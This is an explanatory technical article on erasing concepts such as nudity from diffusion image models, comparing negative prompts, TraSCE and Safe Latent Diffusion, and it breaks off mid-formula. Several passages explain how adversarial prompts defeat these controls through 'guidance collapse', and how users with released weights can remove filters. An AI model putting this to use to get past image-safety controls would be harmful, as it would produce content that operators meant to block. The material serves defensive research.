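# Negative prompts and sampling guidance as baselines for concept erasure in image diffusion models

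## How text-to-image diffusion works and what erasing a concept means

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, is the best known and the one most often used in the research described here. Developers train these models on billions of captioned images from the web, so the models learn to produce much of what is there, including nude bodies, the styles of living painters and the faces of named people. Concept erasure is any intervention meant to stop a trained model from producing one chosen concept without changing its other outputs.

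Many methods erase a concept by altering the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts 26 representative methods by type, and 20 of them fall into the two groups that edit the model. Simpler controls leave the weights alone. An operator can write the unwanted thing into a second text input called a negative prompt, add a guidance term that pushes image generation away from unsafe content, or filter the prompts or the finished images. Whether the more elaborate methods do better than these controls depends partly on how image generation works, since both act on the same few parts of the process.

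### From noise to picture

Training starts from real pictures. The training program mixes a picture with random noise and trains a neural network to estimate the noise. At noise level $t$ the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so that at the highest level almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption $c$. Its output, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, is the noise prediction, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the squared error between prediction and true noise as small as possible on average.

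Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler, the routine that draws the picture, starts with pure noise. At each step it gets a noise prediction and removes a little of the predicted noise. This usually takes about 50 steps, because estimating all the noise at once is extremely hard (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023, *Safe Latent Diffusion*). The random starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture.

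Doing all this on individual pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and they moved the process into a smaller space. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand. Its encoder compresses a picture into a compact grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. For example, if the encoder compresses each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only on the latent (written $z_t$ from here on), and the decoder runs once, at the end. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model.

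### How the prompt reaches the picture

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses a fixed, pretrained encoder named CLIP ViT-L/14, according to the model card CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained to map a picture and its caption to nearby points in a shared space.

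The text vectors enter the noise-predicting network through layers called cross-attention. As Rombach and colleagues define it, each such layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

Each location in the partly denoised latent supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token of the prompt supplies a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). For each location, the layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The vector length $d$ is used only to keep the matches in a workable range. For example, a patch of the latent that is turning into a cat's ear draws mostly on the token "cat". Three learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values. Only the key and value matrices act directly on the prompt, so they are a natural target for methods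 that edit weights.

The prompt only partly determines what the picture shows. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar pictures of a car, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word being in the prompt, while self-attention layers, in which locations of the latent exchange information, helped form the car's features in both cases. Breaking the link between a word and its picture may therefore be enough to erase a painter's style that appears only when a prompt names him, but not to erase nudity, which models produce for many prompts that never mention it.

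### Classifier-free guidance

A model that samples from its plain noise prediction follows the prompt only loosely, so practically all text-to-image systems use a sampling rule called classifier-free guidance (CFG). *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced CFG to replace an earlier method that needed a separate image classifier. CFG requires a model that can predict noise both with and without a prompt, so the training program blanks out the caption on a random share of the examples. CompVis lists this share as 10% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version used in most of the comparisons below.

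At every step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the user's prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and combines the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $s$ exaggerates it. Suppose that for one number in the latent the empty prompt gives a prediction of 0.20 and the user's prompt gives 0.30. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt and returns 0.20. A scale of 1 returns 0.30, the ordinary prediction for that prompt. At 7.5, the setting that Gandikota and colleagues used for their image-quality tests, the result is 0.95, far beyond what the network predicted in either pass. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with a strength $w$, where $s = 1 + w$. Both forms are in use, and a "scale of 3" can mean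 two different things.)

Raising the guidance scale makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off on a model that generates ImageNet object classes at 128 by 128 pixels, using 256 sampling steps. They used FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), and the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence.

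| Scale $s$ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both numbers. Strong guidance made individual images more recognisable but the collection as a whole less like real photographs. FID therefore changes with the guidance scale, so it cannot be used to rank two protected models tested at different scales.

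Ho and Salimans also remarked that the rule raises the likelihood of the image given the prompt and, through a negative term, lowers its likelihood under the unconditional model. They suggested that such subtraction might have other uses. Negative prompts and safety guidance are two of them.

### What counts as erasing a concept

Kim and Qi state the aim of concept erasure as a condition that when a prompt includes the concept, the model's output should not show it. This covers only prompts that include the concept, although models also produce unwanted content for prompts that do not mention it. A model that returned a grey square for every prompt would also meet this condition. A usable method therefore also needs preservation, meaning that the protected model keeps its image quality and its ability to draw everything else.

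Erasure differs from machine unlearning in the strict sense, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. Gandikota and colleagues point out that nobody can list the examples behind a concept such as nudity or an artist's style, because the model learned it from a large and unknown part of the data. Retraining on cleaned data is possible but takes a lot of compute. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on images filtered for explicit content, took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to a figure Gandikota and colleagues cite. When they ran it and version 1.4 on the same prompts, the filtered model produced 417 images with exposed body parts and the older one produced 796. Retraining took this much compute and removed only about half of these images, which explains the interest in methods that act on a model after training.

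There are three places to suppress a concept. The first is the weights, which a developer can change by fine-tuning (further training on a narrow objective) or by a formula that computes new values directly. The developer can change the weights of the noise-predicting network or the text encoder, and Kim and Qi note that an edited encoder also works in other models that use the same encoder. The second is the sampling step, where negative prompts and safety guidance leave the weights alone and change how the noise predictions are combined. The third is outside the model, where a filter can reject or rewrite a prompt before generation or withhold a finished image.

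### Hosted services and released weights

How useful these interventions are depends on who runs the model. On a hosted service, the model runs on the operator's computers and users send prompts. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) assume this arrangement for their tests in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, where the attacker can submit any prompt and any seed but nothing else. When a developer releases the weights, users run the model on their own machines and can edit the code.

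| What a user might change | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Seed, guidance scale | Only if the operator offers the setting | Yes |
| Negative prompt or safety guidance installed by the operator | No | Yes, including removing it |
| Filters on prompts and images | No | Yes, including removing them |
| The text vectors fed to the network | No | Yes |
| The weights | No | Yes, by further training |

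Stable Diffusion is an example of the right-hand column. Its first release included a safety checker, an image classifier that withholds explicit pictures, but users could switch it off because the code was public. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a public website that offered image generation with the model, returned images the checker would have withheld.

Gandikota and colleagues argue for editing weights because of this weakness. A user can delete a filter or guidance term from the code, but an edit to the weights is copied along with the file. They wrote that their method cannot be circumvented even by someone who has the weights, but other researchers later recovered erased concepts from edited models. The last two rows of the table show how much room a user with the weights has to try this. Still, once the weights are public, a negative prompt set by the developer gives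 no protection against a user who does not want it.

### Why a free control is the right baseline

A baseline is a result that a new method must improve on to be worth adopting. Unmodified Stable Diffusion is always one of the baselines, since it shows how often the concept appears without protection. It is easy to improve on, because almost any intervention reduces nudity.

A negative prompt is a harder and fairer test. CFG already runs the network a second time with an empty prompt, so putting words into that prompt needs no training or extra computation, and the operator can undo it by deleting them. Gandikota and colleagues' weight edit took 1,000 steps of fine-tuning for each erased concept, which is a small amount of training. The larger drawbacks, which Jain and colleagues list, are that such methods typically need prompts or images collected for the concept, can damage unrelated concepts,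 and are hard to reverse once a model is in use. The operator of a hosted service therefore has reason to prefer a weight edit only if it leaves less of the unwanted content, or does less damage to everything else, than a few words in the negative prompt.

When a model's weights are released, an edited model could be a better choice than a negative prompt even if it scores worse in a laboratory test, because a determined user will remove the negative prompt. But the test should then include what such a user can do, and testing the edited model only with prompts does not measure that.

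Researchers have not always compared concept erasure with a negative prompt. Gandikota and colleagues included both a negative prompt and safety guidance when they tested the removal of artists' styles. For nudity, their main comparison was between the edited model, safety guidance and the retrained Stable Diffusion 2 models, without a negative prompt.

### Prompt sets, detectors and scores

In most tests of concept erasure, the experimenter generates images from a fixed list of prompts, and an automatic detector marks those that show the concept. The experimenter also uses a separate set of harmless prompts to check whether the model still produces good images.

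The oldest of the common lists is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues built. They searched Lexica's collection of real users' prompts for 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and kept up to 250 results per keyword, leaving 4,703 prompts after removing duplicates. The search matched images rather than words, so many of the prompts look innocent, and a toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5% of them. The other lists in the table are collections of adversarial prompts, which researchers chose to make a protected model produce the concept. The right-hand column gives the share of images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 that a nudity detector flagged, according to Jain and colleagues.

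| Prompt set | Size | Contents | Flagged, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | Real users' prompts, many harmless on their face | 17.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 95 for nudity at each of three text lengths; 750 for violence | Attack prompts made without access to the protected model's weights | 85.3% to 93.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | Attack prompts, also usable without the weights | 95.7% |
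| P4D (Prompt4Debugging) | 151 | Attack prompts optimised against one edited model and one safety-guidance method | 98.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | Attack prompts optimised with access to the weights | 69.7% |

Most evaluations use two detectors, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives a probability for each. The experimenter chooses which body parts count and sets a probability threshold, which was 0.45 in most of the nudity tests by Jain and colleagues. Q16 is a broader classifier for offensive or disturbing images, named after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets that asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 tends to flag too many images, and both detectors make mistakes that can bias a comparison.

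Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts whose output a detector judges to contain the concept, so a lower ASR means a better defence. Some prompt sets are short, so a small gap in ASR can come from only a few images. In a Ring-A-Bell set of 95 prompts, a gap of two or three percentage points between two methods amounts to about two or three images. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Schramowski and colleagues found 39% of unprotected I2P images inappropriate when they counted all seven categories using Q16 and NudeNet together, whereas the table gives 17.8% for nudity alone.

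For preservation, experimenters usually generate thousands of images from the captions of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and compute two scores:

- FID (Fréchet Inception distance) passes the generated images and a set of real photographs through a standard image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets lie in the network's internal features. Lower is better. It describes the whole batch and cannot tell whether any one image matches its caption.
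- CLIP score measures how close each image lies to its prompt in CLIP's shared space of pictures and text. Higher is better, although some authors report the distance instead, in which case lower is better.

The base model's FID varies from one paper to the next. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.50 in the tests of Gandikota and colleagues and 16.71 in those of Jain and colleagues, who generated 10,000 images. A protected model's FID is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base model's FID from the same experiment.

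Tests on COCO captions reveal little about how erasure affects similar concepts, so for objects and styles researchers measure two accuracies instead. Erased-concept accuracy is the rate at which a classifier still recognises the target when the prompt names it (lower is better). Accuracy on unrelated concepts is the same rate for concepts the method should have left alone (higher is better). Gandikota and colleagues measured both on ten ImageNet classes, generating 500 images of each and classifying them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can read images, to identify the artistic style. These accuracies also need to be compared with the unmodified model's. In the ImageNet test, the classifier recognised 99.6% of the unmodified model's French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so an erased-class accuracy of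 10% is a large drop for the French horn and a small one for the cassette player.

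## Negative prompts

A negative prompt describes what the picture should not show, for example "nude" when the user's prompt is "a woman on a beach". The technique came from Stable Diffusion's users, and *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) credits it to AUTOMATIC1111, the pseudonymous developer of a popular interface for the model, in 2022. Users mostly typed in flaws they wanted to avoid, such as "low quality" or "missing fingers". An operator who wants to erase a concept fills in the negative prompt for every user. To suppress nudity, Jain and colleagues used "naked, nude, bare, exposed, stripped, topless, male genitalia, buttocks".

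Writing the exclusion into the ordinary prompt works badly. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that models draw an object more often when the prompt contains "no" or "without" before its name than when the prompt has no negation. The negative prompt avoids this problem because the exclusion comes from a minus sign in the sampling rule, so the network never has to interpret "no".

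### The rule

Negative prompting keeps the CFG rule but puts the negative prompt $n$ where the empty prompt was:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\bigr).$$

Collecting terms gives $s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - (s-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler takes 7.5 times the prediction for the user's prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for the negative prompt. At a scale of 1, the negative prompt's term is zero, so a negative prompt has no effect on a model run without guidance. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) describes the rule as a linear recombination of two predictions, which is more accurate than saying it subtracts words.

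Sampling with a negative prompt takes two network passes per step, as in ordinary CFG. The text encoder converts the negative prompt into vectors once, and the sampler reuses them at every step. With a negative prompt and 50 steps, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took Jain and colleagues 5.45 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a noise prediction had only two numbers, the first for nudity and the second for a beach. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers and do not divide so neatly. The empty prompt gives $(0,0)$, the user's prompt for a nude person on a beach gives $(1,1)$, and the negative prompt gives $(1,0)$. The guidance scale is 7.5.

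Ordinary CFG multiplies the difference between the prompt and the empty prompt by 7.5 and returns $(7.5,\,7.5)$, so it exaggerates both parts of the request. With the negative prompt, the difference is $(1,1)-(1,0)=(0,1)$. The sampler multiplies this by 7.5 and adds the negative prediction back:

$$(1,0) + 7.5\,(0,1) = (1,\,7.5).$$

The beach component has its full strength of 7.5, while the nudity component stays at 1, the value the network gives it without guidance. The negative prompt has therefore removed the amplification of nudity but left its original contribution in place.

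Negative prompting works less well on harmless requests. Suppose the user asks only for a beach, with a prediction of $(0,1)$. CFG would return $(0,7.5)$, but negative prompting returns $(1,0)+7.5\,(-1,1)=(-6.5,\,7.5)$, a strong push away from nudity even though the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) similarly object that a fixed amount of negative guidance distorts details of harmless pictures even when the unwanted concept is absent, and still fails against strong attacks.

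### When a negative prompt takes effect

The effect of a negative prompt changes during sampling as the picture forms. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded the cross-attention between each word and each part of the picture. When "glasses" was in the user's prompt, its attention fell on a woman's head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt, its attention did not reach the right place until the eighth step.

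They attribute the delay to the fact that the two passes start from the same noisy latent but don't interact until the sampler subtracts one prediction from the other. The pass for "glasses" can't place glasses on a face until the pass for "woman" has begun to produce one.

To locate the delay more precisely, they divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the user's prompt (for instance, "glasses" by "woman") and averaged this ratio over ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. For nouns, the ratio peaked at about step 5 and then fell, which they attribute to the object gradually disappearing from the picture. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off at about step 10, when the picture contained an object for the adjective to describe.

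They explain removal as the negative prediction cancelling the matching part of the positive one. In a run that removed a potted plant, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed run, it reached the right corner only at step 8, when the object had nearly formed and subtraction could change only fine details.

Starting early has its own problem. Ban and colleagues found cases in which the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt but did draw them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only. Their explanation has two parts:

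- Subtracting the features of an object from a plain background leaves an imprint in the object's shape. The network's prediction for the user's prompt then shifts towards completing the object. In a test with five pairs of prompts and ten seeds each, this prediction did contain more of the object when the negative prompt was active.
- Noise predictions at neighbouring steps are very similar, with a correlation of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. If the negative prompt stops after a few steps, the shift towards the object continues with nothing to oppose it.

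When the negative prompt stays on for the whole run, the subtraction keeps cancelling the object, so this effect does not produce it. An operator who wants to erase a concept should therefore leave the negative prompt on until the end.

The best step at which to switch on a negative prompt depends on what the user wants to keep. Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt needed about 10 steps to remove an object when switched on at the first step, but only about 4 when switched on at the sixth. It no longer worked if switched on after step 11. They chose steps 5 to 15 and compared this window with use at every step, on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets with five seeds per caption. Judged by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, the removal rate was 54% for the shorter window and 63% for use at every step. The caption of their results table swaps these two rates, but the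 ratio reported beside them (85%) and the paper's discussion fit only the order given here. Human judges gave higher rates, 65% for the shorter window and 80% for use at every step.

In return, the window changed the picture less, with GPT-4V judging its image closer to the original in about 83% of comparisons. This matters to a user who wants to delete a potted plant and keep the room, but for an operator who wants to stop nudity, the extra removals are worth more than an unchanged background. The tests covered ordinary objects and descriptions, without adversarial prompts, so they only show how a negative prompt works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

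### Guidance collapse

Cancellation works when the two predictions agree about the unwanted object and differ about the rest of the picture. An attacker can defeat it with a prompt whose prediction hardly differs from the negative prompt's at all. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that an adversarial prompt gives $(1,\,0.1)$. Negative prompting returns

$$(1,0) + 7.5\,(0,\,0.1) = (1,\,0.75).$$

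The nudity component is still 1, but the beach component has shrunk from 7.5 to 0.75, so nudity is now the larger component. The result is only 0.75 away from the forbidden prediction $(1,0)$, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary request.

Jain and colleagues named this failure guidance collapse. They write $\delta$ for the gap between the two predictions, which is the length of the vector that separates them:

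$$\delta = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) \rVert .$$

Moving $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)$ to the left-hand side of the negative-prompt rule and taking lengths gives

$$\lVert \tilde\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) \rVert = s\,\delta .$$

The distance between the result and the forbidden prediction is the guidance scale times the gap. The push is therefore weakest for prompts that resemble the unwanted concept and strongest for unrelated prompts, the reverse of what a safety control needs. In the example, the gap is 0.1 for the adversarial prompt and about 1.4 for the harmless beach prompt.

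Guidance vanishes entirely when the user's prompt and the negative prompt are the same text. Both passes then receive identical inputs at every step, so $\delta = 0$ and the rule returns $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ at any scale. This is the plain conditional prediction, which ordinary CFG returns at a scale of 1. The model therefore follows the forbidden prompt loosely, as it would without guidance, and nothing steers the image away from it.

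An attacker does not need to know the words in the operator's negative prompt, because the gap depends on the network's predictions, and a string of seemingly random tokens can produce a prediction close to the one for "nude". To check whether real attacks do this, Jain and colleagues measured the gap at each sampling step for harmless prompts and for the shortest of the three Ring-A-Bell nudity sets. The gap fell below 1.0 with probability 0.39 for the adversarial prompts and 0.10 for the harmless ones, and it was smaller for the adversarial prompts throughout sampling.

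The measurement supports the mechanism, but the gaps for adversarial and harmless prompts overlap. For adversarial prompts, the gap stayed at 1.0 or more with probability 0.61, so collapse is partial and may not explain every successful attack. The gap also fell below 1.0 in one in ten harmless measurements, so a rule that treated every small gap as an attack would interfere with some harmless requests.

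Raising the guidance scale fails as a remedy. The push equals $s\,\delta$, so a higher scale also amplifies whatever small difference remains, and the attacker controls that difference. When Jain and colleagues raised the scale from 7.5 to 20, attack success on the middle-length Ring-A-Bell set rose from 28% to 49%, and FID worsened from 18.33 to 25.33.

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, found a related difficulty that arises without an attacker. They trained small models on two-dimensional points that formed wanted and unwanted clusters, and steered samples away from the unwanted ones with a fixed guidance strength. Weak guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters. Strong guidance drove them into regions where the wanted data had few points, the equivalent of a distorted picture. Any fixed strength had to fail in one of these ways because the strength needed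 varied from place to place.

### Two repairs

Jain and colleagues propose TraSCE (Trajectory Steering for Concept Suppression), which changes the sampling rule in two ways without changing the model's weights.

The first change concerns the prediction that the rule falls back on when the difference vanishes, which is called the anchor. In standard negative prompting the anchor is the negative prediction itself, the worst possible choice for a safety control. TraSCE uses the empty prediction:

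$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\bigr).$$

Other researchers had used the formula before TraSCE to combine several conditions in one picture. The distance from the anchor is still $s\,\delta$, so a collapse now leads to the prediction for no prompt. The table applies both rules to the example.

| User's request | Its prediction | Standard negative prompt | Anchored at the empty prediction |
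|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person on a beach | (1, 1) | (1, 7.5) | (0, 7.5) |
| Adversarial prompt | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.75) | (0, 0.75) |
| Same text as the negative prompt | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Beach only | (0, 1) | (−6.5, 7.5) | (−7.5, 7.5) |

Anchoring changes every row by the same amount because it subtracts the difference between the negative and the empty prediction, here $(1,0)$, exactly once. This hardly matters when the guidance term is large, but for the adversarial prompt it removes the whole nudity component. Anchoring doesn't solve the problem in the last row, where the harmless prompt gets a slightly stronger push than before.

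Falling back on the empty prediction is safer but offers no guarantee. The network computes that prediction from the current latent, so if earlier steps have already produced the outline of a nude body, a pass without a prompt may continue to refine it. The adversarial prompt can also still influence the image through the remaining difference, which is 0.75 in the second component here. In a real model, this difference can contain traces of the concept that a two-number example cannot represent.

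The second change acts on the remaining difference. At each step, the sampler slightly adjusts the latent in the direction that brings the two predictions closer together. This induces the collapse on purpose, and with the new anchor a collapse is harmless. The adjustment uses a loss function with a strength $\lambda$ and a width $\sigma$:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \lambda\,\nabla_{z_t} L_t, \qquad L_t = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

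Differentiating the loss produces the factor $\exp(-\delta^2/2\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as the gap $\delta$ grows. With $\sigma = 1$, the setting for nudity, the factor is 0.61 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 3, so the sampler barely adjusts a prompt's prediction when it is far from the negative one. The derivative also contains the gap itself, so the adjustment fades as the gap approaches zero, where the anchor is already sufficient. Other things being equal, the adjustment is strongest at a gap of about $\sigma$.

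One full step of TraSCE runs as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise three times, for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the negative prompt.
2. The sampler computes the gap between the last two predictions and the gradient of the loss, and shifts the latent.
3. It combines the three predictions from before the shift with the anchored rule.
4. It removes the combined noise from the shifted latent and moves to the next step.

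Because the sampler reuses the earlier predictions in the third part, the shift first affects the predictions at the following step.

The effects of the two changes add to each other. On the middle-length Ring-A-Bell set, anchoring alone reduced attack success from 28% to 11%, and both changes together reduced it to 2%, or about two of 95 prompts. Many of these attack prompts are close to gibberish, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that TraSCE's images for them can be less coherent than other methods' images.

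They also tested simpler designs for the gate. One was an abrupt switch that applied ordinary CFG when the gap was above a threshold and the anchored rule when it was below. A threshold of 3.0 blocked nearly all attacks but damaged ordinary pictures, and lower thresholds let more nudity through. Another dropped the gate and pulled the two predictions together for every prompt, which visibly degraded pictures of harmless subjects such as a parked motorcycle.

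TraSCE loses some of the speed that made negative prompts attractive as a baseline. Anchoring requires a third network pass per step, which raised the time per image from 5.45 to 6.80 seconds. Steering requires a gradient through the network at every step, and the full method took 14.29 seconds, about 2.6 times as long as a plain negative prompt. An operator could use anchoring alone, which gives most of the improvement and takes about a quarter longer than a plain negative prompt.

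Some researchers use the name "negative prompting" for a different rule. Choi and colleagues define it as

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \lambda\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a fixed strength for the negative term. This rule subtracts the same amount whatever the user asks for, so its push does not vanish when the two prompts agree. With $\lambda = 1$, a user who types the negative prompt itself gets the empty prediction. The drawback is that the harmless beach prompt loses the same amount. The rule also needs three passes as written. A score for "negative prompting" in one paper may therefore describe a different method from the same label in another.

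### Models with guidance built in

Negative prompts add no computation only if the sampler already runs a second pass at each step, and some newer models use only one. FLUX.1-dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, is guidance-distilled, meaning that its developers trained it to produce the guided result directly. As *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) explains, the network takes the guidance scale as an input, and it runs one pass per step instead of the two in ordinary CFG. This leaves no empty-prompt pass for a negative prompt to replace, so a user who wants one has to add the second pass back, which roughly doubles the computation.

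FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards a picture, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise. For models that predict velocity, *VSF* (2025) gives the same negative prompting formula with velocities instead of noise predictions.

It is less clear how well the added pass works. Ko and colleagues tested it on FLUX-dev with 28 steps and on FLUX-schnell, a faster variant, with 4. Their benchmark has 200 pairs of a prompt and an object that models tend to add unasked, such as a bathtub in "a bathroom". In the examples they show, the CFG-style negative prompt often failed to remove the object or made the picture blurry. They attribute this to predictions that are too far apart, especially with few steps. This is the opposite of guidance collapse and fits the same formula, because a large gap produces a large push and a 4-step sampler has little opportunity to correct it.

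Several methods for these models apply the negative prompt in the attention layers rather than in the final prediction. Ko and colleagues compute the attention output for both prompts and subtract only the part of the negative output that is perpendicular to the positive one, which preserves what the two share. In their human evaluation, this method beat the next best by 18.78% in preference scores. However, it also fails when the user's prompt equals the negative prompt, because the two outputs are then identical, the perpendicular part is zero and the method subtracts nothing. Their benchmark does not test this case, since its prompts never ask for the object that the negative prompt excludes.

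The version of FLUX also matters when comparing results. *Images Talk Back* (2026) reports scores for the original FLUX.1-dev, run with a guidance value of 1.0 and no CFG, separately from scores for a "de-distilled" FLUX. Under the standard rule, a negative prompt would have no effect at a value of 1.0, so researchers have to state which version they tested and how they applied guidance.

Jain and colleagues also ran TraSCE on FLUX.1-dev, where it raised the time per image from 29.62 to 47.58 seconds on an H100. TraSCE greatly reduced nudity, but they compared it there only with the unprotected model and several weight-editing methods, not with a plain negative prompt. The results therefore do not show how much of the reduction came from TraSCE's two repairs.

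## Safety guidance during sampling

If an operator uses the negative prompt as a safety control, users can't use it for their own corrections. Safety guidance adds a separate term to the sampling rule, which leaves the negative prompt free. Schramowski and colleagues introduced it with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which keeps the weights unchanged and has settings for the term's strength, the parts of the latent it affects, and the step at which it starts.

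### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

At each step the network predicts the noise three times: for the empty prompt, for the user's prompt $c$, and for a text $u$ that describes unsafe content. The sampler then computes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \gamma_t\bigr).$$

Without $\gamma_t$ this is ordinary CFG. The safety term is

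$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,u) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr) + s_m\,\nu_t ,$$

where the bracket is the direction from the empty prediction towards the unsafe one, $\mu$ controls how much of it to subtract, and $\nu_t$ is a momentum term. Because $\gamma_t$ sits inside the guidance bracket, the guidance scale $s$ amplifies it too.

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for every number in the latent. For each one, the sampler takes the difference $d$ between the prediction for the user's prompt and the prediction for the unsafe text. If $d$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, then $\mu = \min(1,\, s_S\,|d|)$, where $s_S$ is the safety guidance scale. Otherwise $\mu = 0$ and the safety term leaves that number alone, apart from momentum. (The published formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but Schramowski and colleagues describe a factor clipped at 1.)

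The table applies the rule to four single numbers, with $\lambda = 0.01$, $s_S = 1000$, a guidance scale of 7.5, an empty prediction of 0 and no momentum. The last column shows a standard negative prompt with the same unsafe text.

| Prediction for the prompt | Prediction for the unsafe text | $\mu$ | Plain CFG | SLD | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
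| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | −2.25 | −1.95 |
| 0.3000 | 0.3002 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the prompt and the unsafe text shift the value in the same direction, and SLD cancels the shift. In the second row, the prompt shifts the value much more than the unsafe text does, so SLD keeps it as the user's own content, while the negative prompt weakens it. The threshold mainly adds this selectivity.

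SLD also alters harmless pictures, because its threshold test checks the sign of the difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe text's. A number that the prompt does not affect at all (third row) therefore passes the test and is pushed strongly. In the fourth row the two predictions almost coincide, so $\mu$ shrinks with the difference and most of the ordinary guidance towards the unsafe content remains. If a user typed the unsafe text itself, $\mu$ would be 0 everywhere and the picture would be unprotected. A negative prompt does better in this case, because the guidance collapses and the unsafe content is at least not amplified. At these settings the factor reaches 1 once the difference exceeds 0.001, so this failure is limited to prompts whose predictions nearly match those of the unsafe text.

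During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, the sampler computes the safety term but does not apply it, so the layout forms as it would have without SLD. This delay carries a risk, because Ban and colleagues' experiments on late negative prompts suggest that once an object has formed, subtraction changes only fine details.

The momentum term compensates for part of the delay. It starts at zero and follows the rule

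$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t ,$$

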